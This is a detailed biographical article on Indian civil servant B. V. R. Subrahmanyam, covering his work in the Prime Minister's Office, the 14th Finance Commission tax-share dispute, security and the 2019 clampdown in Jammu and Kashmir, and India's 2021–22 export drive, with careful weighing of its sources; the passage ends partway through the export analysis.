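# B. V. R. Subrahmanyam: Career in the Indian Civil Service, from the Prime Minister's Office to NITI Aayog

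## The Indian civil service and the years in the Prime Minister's Office, 1987–2015

B. V. R. Subrahmanyam (born 1962) is a retired Indian civil servant. He worked in the offices of two prime ministers from rival parties, Manmohan Singh of the Congress and Narendra Modi of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). He then ran the administration of Jammu and Kashmir when it lost its special constitutional status, headed the commerce department, and led NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, from February 2023 to February 2026. Published biographies give only an outline of his years with the two prime ministers. Those years are of wider interest mostly because of a 2023 talk in which he described how Modi, newly in office, tried to hold down the states' share of national taxes.

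### Batch, cadre and deputation

Subrahmanyam belonged to the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the generalist service that staffs the top posts of the central and state governments. Most officers enter by a national examination, and their batch is the year from which the service counts their seniority. The central government permanently assigns each officer to a state, called the officer's cadre. An officer can take a fixed-term posting to the central government, called central deputation, and is due back in the state afterwards. If the state and central governments both want the same officer, the service rules let the central government decide. Senior central appointments need the approval of the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, which the prime minister heads.

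Y. V. Reddy, an IAS officer who became governor of India's central bank, explained the purpose of this system in *Reflections on Policy Making and Governance in India* (2022), the transcript of a discussion at the Centre for Social and Economic Progress, a Delhi think tank. In his view, the constitution provides for the service to link the centre with the states. He described an IAS officer as "in a way an agent of the centre in the state", and sometimes an agent of the state in the centre.

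In its appointment order, NITI Aayog (2023) gave Subrahmanyam's batch as 1987 and his cadre as Chhattisgarh, a state carved out of Madhya Pradesh in 2000. Some online biographies give his batch as 1988, and The Secretariat's short career profile, *B V R Subrahmanyam*, gives it as 1997, but the official order is the authoritative source. He was a joint secretary in Modi's office, as Masood Hussain reported in a 2018 profile for the weekly Kashmir Life, though some profiles call him Modi's private secretary.

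| Dates | Post | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–2004 | Posts in Manipur and Madhya Pradesh | Not dated in published biographies |
| 2004–2008 | Private secretary to Prime Minister Manmohan Singh | Public biographies |
| June 2008 – September 2011 | Senior adviser, World Bank | Hussain |
| March 2012 – March 2015 | Joint secretary, Prime Minister's Office | Hussain |
| March 2015 – June 2018 | Principal secretary, then additional chief secretary (home), Chhattisgarh | Public biographies |
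| June 2018 – May 2021 | Chief secretary, Jammu and Kashmir | Press reports |
| June 2021 – September 2022 | Commerce secretary | Public biographies |
| February 2023 – February 2026 | Chief executive, NITI Aayog | Official order for the start, press reports for the end |

He graduated in mechanical engineering from what is now Delhi Technological University in 1983 and also earned an MBA. Hussain says the MBA is from the London School of Economics, but the Secretariat and other biographies list London Business School, which is more likely because the London School of Economics is not chiefly a business school. The Secretariat also lists a postgraduate degree in economics from the World Trade Institute at the University of Bern.

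Very little is on record about his first seventeen years of service. The speaker's biography in CSEP's *Fiscal Transparency in India* (2023), a seminar programme, says he held "important positions" in Manipur and Madhya Pradesh. NITI Aayog's official profile mentions Madhya Pradesh but not Manipur. Neither gives a district, department or year. The CSEP biography also credits him with a book, *Conduct in Government*, and with teaching at the academy in Mussoorie where IAS officers train.

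### Working for two prime ministers

The Prime Minister's Office (PMO) advises the prime minister and coordinates the ministries. Its formal standing is fairly recent. N. K. Singh, who served there under Atal Bihari Vajpayee, recalled in the CSEP discussion that L. K. Jha, the first secretary to the prime minister, refused to start work under Lal Bahadur Shastri in the 1960s until the government had written the office into its rules of business. The job still remained loosely defined. Vajpayee replied "What work? Everything" when Singh asked him what he should do.

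Subrahmanyam was private secretary to Manmohan Singh during Singh's first term as prime minister, and Hussain counts him among the most powerful officers of that PMO. A private secretary works closest to the prime minister, managing the diary, the flow of papers and requests for meetings, and has influence more through access than rank. Hussain also reports a claim that bears directly on Subrahmanyam's later career. A Kashmiri politician told Hussain that Subrahmanyam handled Kashmir for the prime minister and organised most of the Round Table Conferences, the government's talks with the region's political parties. The claim is weak because Hussain does not name the politician, who did not know Subrahmanyam personally.

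From June 2008 he spent just over three years at the World Bank. Hussain calls him a senior adviser there, while according to CSEP's biography he worked on the bank's board. Both descriptions would be accurate if he advised one of the board's executive directors, who represent member countries. This is a common posting for IAS officers.

In 2012, Chhattisgarh's BJP chief minister, Raman Singh, asked for Subrahmanyam's return because he had never worked in the state since its creation, P. R. Ramesh reported that year in *Open* magazine, in a passage that Hussain quotes. Manmohan Singh refused. He wrote that he had chosen Subrahmanyam because he needed an officer experienced in sensitive matters and "someone who enjoys my trust and confidence". The letter is known only through Ramesh's report. If it is genuine, it is the best evidence of Subrahmanyam's standing with Manmohan Singh, because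 it shows a Congress prime minister overriding a state's ordinary claim on its own officer to keep him.

Subrahmanyam returned to the PMO in March 2012 as a joint secretary, two ranks below secretary, the top civil service post in a ministry. A joint secretary in the PMO handles a group of ministries or subjects, examines proposals from them, advises the prime minister on those proposals and follows up on the decisions. He stayed for ten months after Modi took office in May 2014. Hussain writes of a decade in the PMO, but the dates add up to about seven years, interrupted by Subrahmanyam's time at the World Bank.

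### The states' share of taxes

The best-documented episode of those ten months concerns the Finance Commission, the independent constitutional body that recommends, normally every five years, how the centre should share its tax revenue with the states. The Thirteenth Commission had set the states' share at 32%. The president appointed the Fourteenth in January 2013, with Y. V. Reddy as chair. Modi, then chief minister of Gujarat, was among those who lobbied it. *CM stresses for a paradigm shift in Finance Commission’s approach*, on narendramodi.in, reports that he urged Reddy's team to send more money to states with fiscal discipline and growth. According to The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, he wanted half of all central taxes to go to the states.

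By the time the commission finished, Modi was prime minister, and his government would have to pay the states their share. The commission submitted its report on 15 December 2014, as Rashtrapati Bhavan's *14th Finance Commission Submits Its Report* (2014) records, and recommended a 42% share for the states. Finance minister Arun Jaitley accepted the figure in Parliament on 24 February 2015, according to Governance Now's *Finance panel wants more funds for states and centre agrees* (2015), and the budget was due four days later. On 27 February Modi presented the higher share to Parliament as his government's own commitment to stronger states.

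Subrahmanyam, by then head of NITI Aayog, told a different story at the CSEP seminar on 3 July 2023. The Federal's *Modi sought to cut state funds, Finance Commission resisted it* quotes him describing a "tripartite discussion between Dr Reddy, me and the Prime Minister". It lasted about two hours, with nobody from the finance ministry present. Reddy would not change his position. According to Prabal's *PMO tried to reduce states’ share in taxes*, Reddy ended by telling Subrahmanyam to "go and tell your boss that he has no choice". Subrahmanyam said acceptance then came so late that "four of us recast the entire budget in two days".

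The seminar was open to the public and streamed live, but the story went unnoticed for half a year. Bizz Buzz's *States need to be transparent about finances* (2023), published the next morning, covered his call for states to report their finances more openly and for a fiscal council to monitor public debt, but did not mention Reddy. Nitin Sethi of The Reporters' Collective had been in the audience, and he and Shreegireesh Jalihal published their investigation with Al Jazeera on 18 January 2024.

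Jalihal and Sethi report in *Video lost! Who is hiding that Modi pressured the Finance Commission* that CSEP's video of the seminar became private two hours after they sent questions to the PMO, and that the transcript disappeared later, on the day of publication. The timing suggests a connection, but nobody has explained publicly who ordered the removal or why. They say they put the transcript on their own website, but the quotations in general circulation still come through them, so the accuracy of the wording depends on how carefully they reproduced it.

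Opposition politicians took up the story the same day. ETV Bharat's *PM Modi attempted to intimidate 14th Finance Commission, cut state funds massively* (2024) reported that Jairam Ramesh of the Congress accused Modi of an unconstitutional attempt to "intimidate" the commission. Prabal, writing in a newspaper close to the Congress, had seen no reaction from the PMO, the finance ministry or NITI Aayog eight hours after the story appeared. None of them, nor Subrahmanyam or Reddy, appear to have responded since.

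### How far the account can be trusted

Subrahmanyam took part in the events, and he had little to gain by inventing a story that embarrassed the prime minister under whom he held a senior post. The dates also fit his account. The government accepted the new tax share on a Tuesday and presented its budget that Saturday, so it had to rework its figures in a hurry unless it had prepared for both outcomes. However, he was speaking from memory more than eight years later, and neither of the other two men has confirmed what he said.

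The Reporters' Collective describes Subrahmanyam as a "go-between", which is hard to reconcile with a three-way conversation, because someone speaking directly with the prime minister would not need an aide to pass him a message. The description suggests that at least part of the exchange took place without Modi in the room.

An earlier remark by Reddy weakens Subrahmanyam's account, but only slightly. In the 2022 discussion at CSEP, the moderator asked him for an example of a strong disagreement with a prime minister. Reddy replied that he had had "very little direct contact with the Prime Ministers", except for Manmohan Singh. He then described two disagreements, over licences for Singapore's banks and over foreign takeovers of Indian ones, both from his time at the central bank. A two-hour meeting with Modi about the largest transfer of money in Indian public finance would have been a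 better example. But "very little" contact does not rule out such a meeting, and a retired official may prefer to keep it private.

The 33% figure needs more caution than it usually gets, and is safer treated as second-hand than as a documented demand. Prabal reports Subrahmanyam as saying that Modi wanted a share of 33%, or something close to it. The Federal gives 33% as the position of both Modi and the finance ministry. Neither quotes Subrahmanyam saying the number, and it is also missing from the quotations in Jalihal and Sethi's own summary of the talk.

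The reporters claim that Modi breached the constitution, arguing that the cabinet can accept or reject a commission's recommendation but cannot bargain over it. Subrahmanyam makes no such claim in the published quotations. Under Article 280 of the constitution, the commission makes its recommendations to the president, and under Article 281 the president lays them before Parliament with a note on the action taken. Neither article mentions talks with the prime minister, but such talks are not unusual in themselves. The next commission, the Fifteenth, included meetings with the prime minister and the finance minister in the annexes to its report. A commission is also not wholly separate from the government. Rai and Vaishnav (2023), in *Fiscal Transfers Amidst Party System Change*, point out that most of its staff are civil servants whose careers the government of the day can shape.

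How defensible the conversation was depends largely on when it took place, and the published accounts do not date it. If it was before 15 December 2014, Modi was pressing a commission that was still at work, much as he had done from Gujarat, though with far more power over the outcome. If it was later, he was asking the chairman to withdraw finished advice, which is much harder to defend. Even then, "impropriety" seems a better word than "breach", since the reporters cite no rule against it and the government eventually accepted the 42%.

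### What the difference was worth

Indian budgets use the crore (ten million) and the lakh crore (one trillion). According to the Ministry of Finance's *Report of the Fourteenth Finance Commission* (2015), the states were to receive Rs 5.26 lakh crore in 2015–16 at the new share, up from Rs 3.48 lakh crore the year before. A share of 33% of the same pool would have given them:

5.26 × 33 ÷ 42 ≈ Rs 4.13 lakh crore

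That is about Rs 1.13 lakh crore less in a single year, or nearly two-thirds of the increase. In a similar estimate published by the Indian Economic Service, the rise from 32% to 42% would have cost the centre about Rs 1.20 lakh crore, or 0.9% of GDP, if applied to the 2014–15 budget.

But the jump from 32% to 42% overstates what the states gained. Reddy and his co-author G. R. Reddy, an adviser to the Telangana government, told The Hindu that the fair comparison is between 39% and 42%, because the commission had moved other transfers into the tax share and ended its grants for particular sectors. If they are right, a share of 33% on the new basis would have been a cut of about six points, unless the centre had made up the loss with grants.

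The Reporters' Collective says the hurried budget halved the money for welfare schemes for women, children and others, and The Federal reports that the allocation for school education was cut by 18.4%. These are the reporters' findings, not Subrahmanyam's, and they cover only central spending. The states now had more money to spend as they chose, but G. R. Reddy argued that the centre had used it up by raising the states' contribution to joint schemes. Telangana's bill for these schemes rose from about Rs 2,000 crore in 2014 to Rs 3,500 crore in 2015–16.

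### Cesses, surcharges and opaque budgets

The centre could also keep more of its revenue through cesses and surcharges, which are levies on top of ordinary taxes that it need not share with the states. Subrahmanyam told the seminar that there was "an increasing use of cesses and surcharges" to raise revenue and that the states were "increasingly choked for revenue". Opposition-run state governments had complained of this for years, but he was speaking from inside the central government. The reporters present the levies as Modi's second attempt at what Reddy had refused him, but that motive does not appear in the published quotations.

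The trend is real and began before Modi's government. According to Reddy's own book, as summarised in Business Standard's *Reshaping India's fiscal architecture*, cesses and surcharges rose from 2.3% of the centre's gross tax revenue in 1980–81 to 14.3% in the budget for 2018–19. Prabal puts them at 28% for 2021–22, or Rs 7.6 lakh crore out of Rs 27 lakh crore. The Rs 7.6 lakh crore includes Rs 1.05 lakh crore from a cess that the centre collected to compensate the states for revenue lost to the new goods and services tax. Without that cess, the proportion is about 24%.

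The states' share of tax revenue has still grown somewhat. *The Finance Commission's Fiscal Shell Game*, a Janata Weekly article hostile to the government, calculates that the states received 28.73% of gross tax revenue, including cesses and surcharges, in 2010–11 and will receive 32.16% under the 2026–27 budget. That is a gain of less than three and a half points, compared with a headline gain of about ten.

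His bluntest words at the seminar were about the budget documents, which he called "covered in layers and layers of attempt to cover the truth". He said officials waited for analyses by Citibank or JP Morgan to learn the real position. He was sure that if the accounts were ever opened up, "you will have a Hindenburg", a reference to the American short-seller Hindenburg Research, which had accused the Adani Group of accounting fraud six months earlier. Prabal summarises him as alleging "fraud" in public budgets, but the quotations do not use that word and describe concealment, which is a lesser charge.

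He gave the example of off-budget borrowing, in which government-owned bodies take out loans that the government repays, keeping the debt out of the headline deficit. The Modi government had begun to disclose such loans, but without their dates, terms or interest rates. "Nothing is known," he said. India's national auditor had made a similar complaint in 2022, when it found that the disclosure statement did not properly account for Rs 1.69 lakh crore. Subrahmanyam also criticised the states, saying that five southern ones accounted for 93% of the previous year's off-budget borrowing.

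The 42% share took effect on 1 April 2015. Subrahmanyam had left the PMO in March for Chhattisgarh, whose government had asked for him three years earlier.

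## Security and administration in Chhattisgarh and Jammu and Kashmir, 2015–2021

Subrahmanyam ran Chhattisgarh's home department for three years. The department answers to a minister, oversees the state police and deals with the home ministry in Delhi on security. The police chief commands operations. Subrahmanyam was also in charge of prisons and transport, according to Ghose (2018) in *BVR Subrahmanyam could be J&K's chief secretary*.

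### The Maoist insurgency in Bastar

The department's hardest problem was Bastar, a forested region of seven districts in southern Chhattisgarh. It was the strongest base of the Communist Party of India (Maoist), a banned guerrilla group whose fighters are also known as Naxalites. The state police fought them alongside the Central Reserve Police Force (CRPF) and other units under Delhi's command. According to Scroll, the home ministry counted 45,000 central troops and more than 20,000 state police in Bastar in April 2017, so most of the forces fighting there did not answer to Subrahmanyam's department.

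Ghose's article, published as Subrahmanyam left for Kashmir, is the fullest account of his work in Chhattisgarh. Ghose credits him with better coordination between the two forces, a plan to speed up road building, and regular visits to dangerous areas. Subrahmanyam also kept buses off the roads where operations were under way, to avoid casualties. The visits are the best documented, since Ghose photographed him on one. Most of the rest comes from officials who would not give their names. Ghose also writes that the police went on the offensive during Subrahmanyam's tenure, but not that he ordered it. Hussain, profiling him a month later, found "nothing much on record" about his contribution.

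Hussain cites a report that Subrahmanyam oversaw almost 700 km of new roads in Bastar, but that number looks like a target. Business Standard reported in spring 2017 that the state planned to build 698 km in Maoist-affected areas by 2018 and had finished 435 km. The state may have completed the rest before Subrahmanyam left in June 2018, but 435 km is the last firm figure.

On 24 April 2017 Maoists killed 25 CRPF men who were guarding road workers near Burkapal, in Sukma district. Six weeks earlier they had killed 12 on the same duty in the same district. The state put the road works on hold, and an intelligence official told Business Standard that the CRPF no longer wanted to protect them. Press reports blamed poor coordination between the state police and the central forces. The home ministry denied this, though it was defending its own force as well as the state's. Officials later praised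 Subrahmanyam, however, for coordination between the state and central forces.

One of the unnamed officials Ghose cited said that Maoist incidents had declined over the three years and that single attacks were killing fewer people, except at Burkapal. The home ministry's yearly figures support only the first claim. Incidents in Chhattisgarh fell from 466 in 2015 to 373 in 2017, but deaths among civilians and security forces rose from 101 to 130. Neither trend is strong evidence of Subrahmanyam's own effect, given how many troops the central government had in the region.

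In January 2017 the National Human Rights Commission made a preliminary finding that Chhattisgarh police had raped or assaulted 16 women in Bastar, and it held the state government vicariously liable. The attacks took place during the police offensive, in the autumn and winter of 2015–16, when Subrahmanyam headed the home department. If he deserves credit for the police's more aggressive approach, his department is also accountable for their conduct. The published profiles of him do not connect him personally to the attacks, but they also do not mention the finding.

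### Chief secretary under governor's rule

Jammu and Kashmir had faced an armed insurgency, backed by Pakistan, since the late 1980s. Unlike other states, it also had its own constitution, under Article 370 of the Indian constitution. On 19 June 2018 the BJP left its coalition with the regional Peoples Democratic Party (PDP), and the chief minister, Mehbooba Mufti, resigned. The next day the central government announced that it was sending Subrahmanyam to the state, where he became chief secretary, its highest-ranking civil servant.

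The speed of the change suggests that it was planned. The Hindu reported that the central government had given the sitting chief secretary, B. B. Vyas, another year in the post only the month before, and had amended the service rules to do so. Insiders told Hussain that work on a new governing body began before the coalition fell.

The State Administrative Council had five members: Governor N. N. Vohra, his three advisers and the chief secretary. A chief secretary normally carries out the decisions of an elected cabinet, but as a council member Subrahmanyam took part in making decisions. One of the advisers, K. Vijay Kumar, also knew Bastar, where the home ministry had sent him after the Burkapal attack.

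Hussain's profile describes Subrahmanyam as a severe manager. On his first day, he made it compulsory to use the biometric attendance machines that government offices already had. He reprimanded a senior officer for arriving a few minutes late and refused courtesy calls. When an official mentioned a contingency plan in case militants attacked Hindu pilgrims, he replied that he would sign the official's dismissal within 15 minutes of any attack. These stories came from officials who had known him for a few weeks, and they show that he frightened the bureaucracy into punctuality but not whether he improved how it governed.

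### August 2019

On 5 August 2019 the president applied the whole Indian constitution to Jammu and Kashmir, ending its autonomy. Parliament then split the state into two union territories, Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh, which the central government controls more directly. Modi and his home minister, Amit Shah, made these decisions. Subrahmanyam took part in the preparations and the accompanying security clampdown.

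How much Subrahmanyam knew beforehand is uncertain. According to Kashmir Life, Shah told the home secretary on 5 June to start planning, and Delhi had also called Subrahmanyam in to meet the prime minister. Hussain's *An Unusual Exit* goes further, saying that Subrahmanyam told a group of visiting editors early that year what the government had in mind. But Open's *Good Morning Kashmir* lists him among those who had to tighten security, and says that most people close to Modi and Shah had only vague ideas of the real plan. He may well have known the aim but not the legal method.

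The Free Press Journal reports that on the night of 4 August, Subrahmanyam received a "blueprint" of security measures and instructed the police chief, Dilbagh Singh, to put political leaders under house arrest, cut mobile phones and landlines, and ban public gatherings. Onmanorama's *How Amit Shah achieved Modi's Mission Kashmir with surgical precision* (2019) gives the same account in nearly the same words, so the two should be treated as one source. If the account is right, Subrahmanyam gave the orders locally but did not devise the measures.

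The legal papers indicate that officials other than the chief secretary issued the orders. Under the telecom rules of 2017, a state's home secretary orders a shutdown. In an emergency, a senior officer authorised by the home secretary can order one, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. The chief secretary chairs a committee that must check within five working days whether the shutdown is lawful. When the Supreme Court examined the shutdown, the government produced eight orders. Police inspectors general had issued four, and the home department's principal secretary had issued the other four to confirm them, according to Ramana (2020), in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*. District magistrates banned the gatherings, and the government told the Lok Sabha (2019), the lower house of Parliament, that magistrates had also ordered the detentions.

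Subrahmanyam issued none of the eight orders. But if the press account of 4 August is correct, he told the police to cut the phones and then had to review whether that was legal. This would be a serious flaw in the safeguard, which depends on the reviewer not having started the shutdown.

### The briefing of 16 August

Subrahmanyam became the public face of the clampdown when he briefed reporters in Srinagar on 16 August. He said that the restrictions had prevented "any loss of human life" and that intelligence had pointed to imminent terrorist attacks. Most phone lines would work again over the weekend and schools would reopen after it, according to Rediff's *Phone lines in Kashmir to be restored over weekend* (2019). In a written statement the same day, the Government of Jammu & Kashmir (2019) said it expected life to become "completely normal" over the next few days.

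Some of this was misleading. He spoke of "a few preventive detentions", but The Wire reported more than 1,300 arrests by then, including those of three former chief ministers. The government later said it had taken 5,161 people into preventive custody in the Kashmir Valley from 4 August and still held 609 of them in early December.

The claim about deaths and injuries is harder to settle. The written statement said that nobody had died or suffered serious injury "during the course of maintaining peace and order". The Wire cited media reports of a boy who died after jumping into a river while CRPF men were chasing him, and of people blinded by pellets. If those reports are accurate, the statement was false about injuries, and it could be true about deaths only if the quoted phrase is read narrowly enough to exclude the boy's.

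His timetable for restoring phone service was also far too optimistic. In mid-October the government was still telling the Supreme Court that it had relaxed "some of the restrictions" on mobiles and landlines. He had given no date for restoring the internet. Mobile users across the Valley got it back in late January 2020, but only at 2G speeds and for approved websites. They could not use other websites until March.

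### What the Supreme Court decided

In January 2020 three judges ruled on the shutdown, with N. V. Ramana writing for the court. They held that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely, that it had to publish its orders so that people could challenge them, and that any restriction had to be proportionate. They also ordered the chief secretary's committee to review each shutdown every seven working days. They told the authorities to review the existing orders, but did not strike those orders down or restore internet access.

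The case returned within months, because the pandemic had moved lessons and medical advice online while mobile internet stayed at 2G. The petitioners alleged that Jammu and Kashmir had never set up the review committee. The government replied that it had followed the court's directions, and the judges did not settle the point. In *Foundation for Media Professionals v. Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* (2020), the Supreme Court of India decided that a committee of local officials might be unable to judge questions of national security. It gave the review to a new committee headed by the central home secretary, with the central communications secretary and Subrahmanyam as the other members. The court found the petitioners' case worth considering in normal times, but left it to the governments that had imposed or defended the restrictions. The Quint's *MHA Claims Special Committee Met on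 10 June, Upheld 4G Ban* reports that, according to the home ministry's affidavit, the committee met on 10 June and kept the 4G ban.

Five judges decided the larger constitutional case only in December 2023, upholding the end of the region's special status. They did not rule on whether Parliament could turn the state into a union territory, since the government had promised to restore statehood. Their judgment concerned the powers of the president and Parliament, not how officials ran the clampdown.

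### "Broken state"

Jammu and Kashmir became a union territory on 31 October 2019, and Subrahmanyam was responsible for the administrative work of the change. He later told reporters that his staff had divided 300,000 employees between the two new territories in 15 days and drawn up a separate five-month budget.

He gave those details in August 2020, a year after the clampdown, in interviews that became notorious for his other remarks. He said that Jammu and Kashmir had been a "broken state" and that "the whole state was a big ponzi scheme". He blamed "unbelievable levels of fraud" by mainstream and separatist leaders, and said that not a "single soul had cried" when the government detained them. ThePrint also quotes him as saying that Modi told him in 2018 to "clean up the administration, rebuild it" and hand it back to the local people.

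The lack of tears proves little, because the government had banned gatherings and cut phone service. His stronger evidence was about public jobs. In The Morung Express' *J&K was run like a Ponzi scheme*, he described a programme that hired 2,700 sports graduates at Rs 3,000 a month with a promise of permanent teaching posts after seven years. Another took on 12,500 young people as short-term volunteers and later promised them permanent jobs. Both were patronage schemes, and they fit the Ponzi comparison fairly well, since each government won support with salaries that a later one would have to pay.

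His point about money was weaker. He said the region raised Rs 10,000–12,000 crore a year against a budget of Rs 1 lakh crore, and concluded that "we are stealing the money of the government of India". The region did depend on central grants, but this was not theft, because the central government had chosen to pay them.

Kashmir Life's *Top Officers Statement Triggers Political Tsunami In Kashmir* records that the parties replied within a day or so. The Peoples Conference told Subrahmanyam to speak "within his pay and grade". The National Conference said he sounded exactly like the BJP and should resign and enter politics. The PDP, some of whose leaders were still in detention, called him colonial. A leader of the newer Apni Party accused him of breaking the service rules that keep civil servants out of politics. Subrahmanyam had said he was talking "like a bureaucrat who has seen the system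 from inside". That defence would apply to his remarks about job schemes, but hardly to his remark about the detained politicians, who could not easily answer him.

M. Y. Tarigami of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), a legal party with no link to the Maoists, replied by asking what was stopping the administration from naming and prosecuting people in authority if they had committed fraud. By then, it had held power for two years with no elected government to obstruct it. The PDP claimed that the administration had not established a case against any politician.

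Haseeb Drabu, a former finance minister of the state who had also once chaired J&K Bank, answered with statistics. Drabu, in *Why Jammu and Kashmir Is Not As Bad*, compared the region with the rest of India:

| Indicator | Jammu and Kashmir | India |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 74 years | 68 years |
| Fully immunised children | 75% | 62% |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 24 | 34 |
| Pupils per teacher | 16 | 24 |
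| Poverty | 10.4% | 21.9% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 6% |

For girls' schooling he compared the region only with Gujarat, Modi's home state: 87% of girls were in school against 65%.

Drabu also corrected two of Subrahmanyam's facts. The region had received its first World Bank project in 1978, not around 2011. J&K Bank, which Subrahmanyam had called "accountable to none", answered to the central bank, the stock market regulator and the national auditor. Drabu had his own record to defend, but both corrections are specific and easy to check.

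His figures refute the idea of a failed society, but not the charge of corruption. Generous central funding can pay for clinics and teachers while officials steal part of it, and 16 pupils per teacher may partly reflect the patronage hiring that Subrahmanyam described. Drabu himself wrote of "systemic corruption in Kashmir", which he blamed on weak democratic institutions, and argued that the new rulers were no better. They had made 30,000 temporary teachers permanent despite the surplus, and the previous governor had ordered J&K Bank to hire candidates who had failed its entrance examination.

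### The stalled projects

Subrahmanyam asked people to be patient until development arrived. The best measure of what he had delivered by then is the programme to finish abandoned public works, such as roads, bridges and water schemes. Greater Kashmir reported that officials had listed 2,323 delayed projects at the chief secretary's direction. In September 2018 the council he sat on created a corporation that could borrow up to Rs 8,000 crore to complete them.

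By August 2020, by the government's count, it had sanctioned 2,273 projects worth Rs 5,979 crore and completed 506, or 22%. Verma's *Over 600 languishing projects of much public importance completed in J&K*, published the same week, cites official figures with a higher total of 606 completed projects, at a cost of Rs 776 crore. These cost about Rs 1.3 crore each, half the average for all sanctioned projects, so the administration seems to have finished the smaller ones first. Only 20 of the 606 had been waiting for more than 15 years.

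The work continued, and the government told the upper house of Parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2021), that it had completed 1,192 projects by December 2021, six months after Subrahmanyam left. This is a solid achievement, probably his best in the region. Higher taxes on fuel and vehicles helped repay the corporation's loans. Departments still left works unfinished. Outlook Business' *CAG Red Flags Incomplete Work On 397 Projects Worth Rs 1,518 Crore* reports that the national auditor found 397 overdue works in four departments in March 2022, and that departments had started 378 of them since 2019.

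Despite the promise of wider economic gains, Drabu (2025), in *J&K Economy*, found slower income growth and higher unemployment in the six years after 2019. He acknowledged, however, that strikes and shutdowns had stopped disrupting business. Subrahmanyam was in charge for less than two of those years, and the pandemic began partway through that time.

### Friction and departure

Subrahmanyam served under four heads of the administration and, by Hussain's account, fell out with at least two. Satya Pal Malik, governor from August 2018, complained that Subrahmanyam, his chief secretary, kept information from him. At one point Subrahmanyam flew to Delhi and offered to give up the job. G. C. Murmu, the first lieutenant governor of the new union territory, used to joke that he had two guns, one for the chief secretary and one for the police chief. Hussain relies on unnamed officials and politicians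 and plainly dislikes Subrahmanyam, but the pattern is believable because an officer the prime minister had personally chosen had less reason to defer to a governor.

Jammu and Kashmir's change from a state to a union territory, which Subrahmanyam had helped to carry out, reduced his own power. A lieutenant governor runs a union territory on Delhi's behalf, which leaves the chief secretary less room to act alone. After Manoj Sinha became lieutenant governor in August 2020, his office made sure that its decisions prevailed. Subrahmanyam reportedly told people in private that his role had really ended on 5 August 2019.

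Subrahmanyam had hoped for a bigger job in Delhi. In 2019 ThePrint's *Top J&K IAS officer in home secretary race* called him the likely next home secretary, but the post went to Ajay Bhalla. Hussain adds that Subrahmanyam wanted to be foreign secretary. This is less likely, since that post normally goes to a career diplomat.

On 27 May 2021 the Appointments Committee moved Subrahmanyam to the commerce department. Opinions of his three-year tenure differed sharply. Rohmetra's *Centre begins exercise to find substitute to Subrahmanyam* reported that officials said he had resolved administrative problems pending for decades. Sajad Lone, leader of the Peoples Conference, called him "the darkest person in the darkest hours of Kashmir".

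Bhalla's letter, which Kashmir Life (2021) printed, said that Arun Kumar Mehta would take over when Subrahmanyam gave up charge, which he did not do until 7 June. Before then, the administration ordered its department heads to send their files to Mehta. Omar Abdullah, a former chief minister whom the government had detained in 2019, wrote that he had never seen such an order, and that it read as if Subrahmanyam "wasn't too keen to hand over charge".

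## Exports and trade agreements as Commerce Secretary, 2021–2022

The commerce secretary is the most senior civil servant in the Department of Commerce, which manages India's foreign trade. The secretary advises the commerce minister, supervises the negotiators and oversees the office that issues India's import and export rules. The minister settles policy with the cabinet, answers for it in Parliament and signs the agreements. Piyush Goyal was the minister in Subrahmanyam's time. For example, the department's *Major Achievements of DoC for May 2022* (2022) records that Goyal met ministers from 12 other countries that month to discuss a new Indo-Pacific economic pact, while Subrahmanyam wrote official letters.

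Under the order of 27 May 2021, he first joined as an officer on special duty, a temporary position that lets an incoming official learn the job. He became secretary when Anup Wadhawan retired on 30 June, according to The Tribune's *JK Chief Secretary to move to Centre as Commerce Secretary*.

### The $400 billion target

Modi set a target of $400 billion in goods exports for the financial year from April 2021 to March 2022. The previous record was $330 billion, in 2018–19. The target predated Subrahmanyam's tenure, since Swarajya's *Recovery in India's exports broad-based* quotes Wadhawan, then still secretary, defending it. Subrahmanyam's department added a plan for reaching it.

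siliconindia's *New Record High* (2022) carries the ministry's account of how the plan worked. The department divided the $400 billion by region, country and product group. Officials then tracked each part through India's embassies and the export promotion councils, which represent exporters of particular goods, and tried to correct shortfalls during the year.

Subrahmanyam described the plan to the Confederation of Indian Industry, a business lobby, on 11 August 2021. He wanted to promote 31 commodities in 200 countries, according to ANI's *India lays roadmap for targeted USD 1 trillion in exports of goods* (2021), which misprints the target as $400 million. He argued that 70% of India's exports were in goods that made up only 30% of world trade, so the country had to move from raw materials and cheap products to more valuable ones. The government was also ending export subsidies that broke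 world trade rules and instead refunding taxes exporters had paid.

He then announced goals for 2027–28 of $1 trillion in goods exports and $700 billion in services exports, and promised a new foreign trade policy by mid-September. The new policy had still not been issued when he retired a year later. The government kept extending the old one, eventually to March 2023, according to the Ministry of Finance's economic survey for 2022–23.

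Exports passed $400 billion on 21 March 2022. It was the first time in several years that India had met its export target, according to The Hindu's *How significant is the attainment of India’s $400 billion exports target?* (2022). The Department of Commerce published these preliminary figures after the year ended:

| US$ billion | 2019–20 | 2020–21 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods exports | 313.4 | 291.8 | 417.8 |
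| – petroleum products | 41.3 | 25.8 | 65.0 |
| – everything else | 272.1 | 266.0 | 352.8 |
| Goods imports | 474.7 | 394.4 | 610.2 |
| Trade deficit | 161.4 | 102.6 | 192.4 |

Officials later revised the export total to $419.65 billion (Rediff, 2022) and then to $422 billion, the figure most accounts now use.

### Where the increase came from

Much of the increase came before the plan could have had any effect. IndBiz's *How India can achieve its export target of US$400 bn for FY22* (2021), published on the day of Subrahmanyam's speech, gives exports of $130.6 billion for April to July 2021, up from $75.1 billion a year earlier. This $55 billion increase is more than two-fifths of the full-year gain. Wadhawan was secretary for three of those four months, and the earlier figure is from the months of India's first Covid lockdown.

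Petroleum products, which India refines largely from imported crude, accounted for $39 billion of the $126 billion rise, or 31%. Nearly all of this increase came from higher prices. A minister told the Rajya Sabha (2022) that the quantity exported rose from 56.8 to 62.7 million tonnes, while its value, on the petroleum ministry's narrower count, doubled from $21.4 billion to $44.4 billion. India had exported more in 2019–20, 65.7 million tonnes, but earned less from it.

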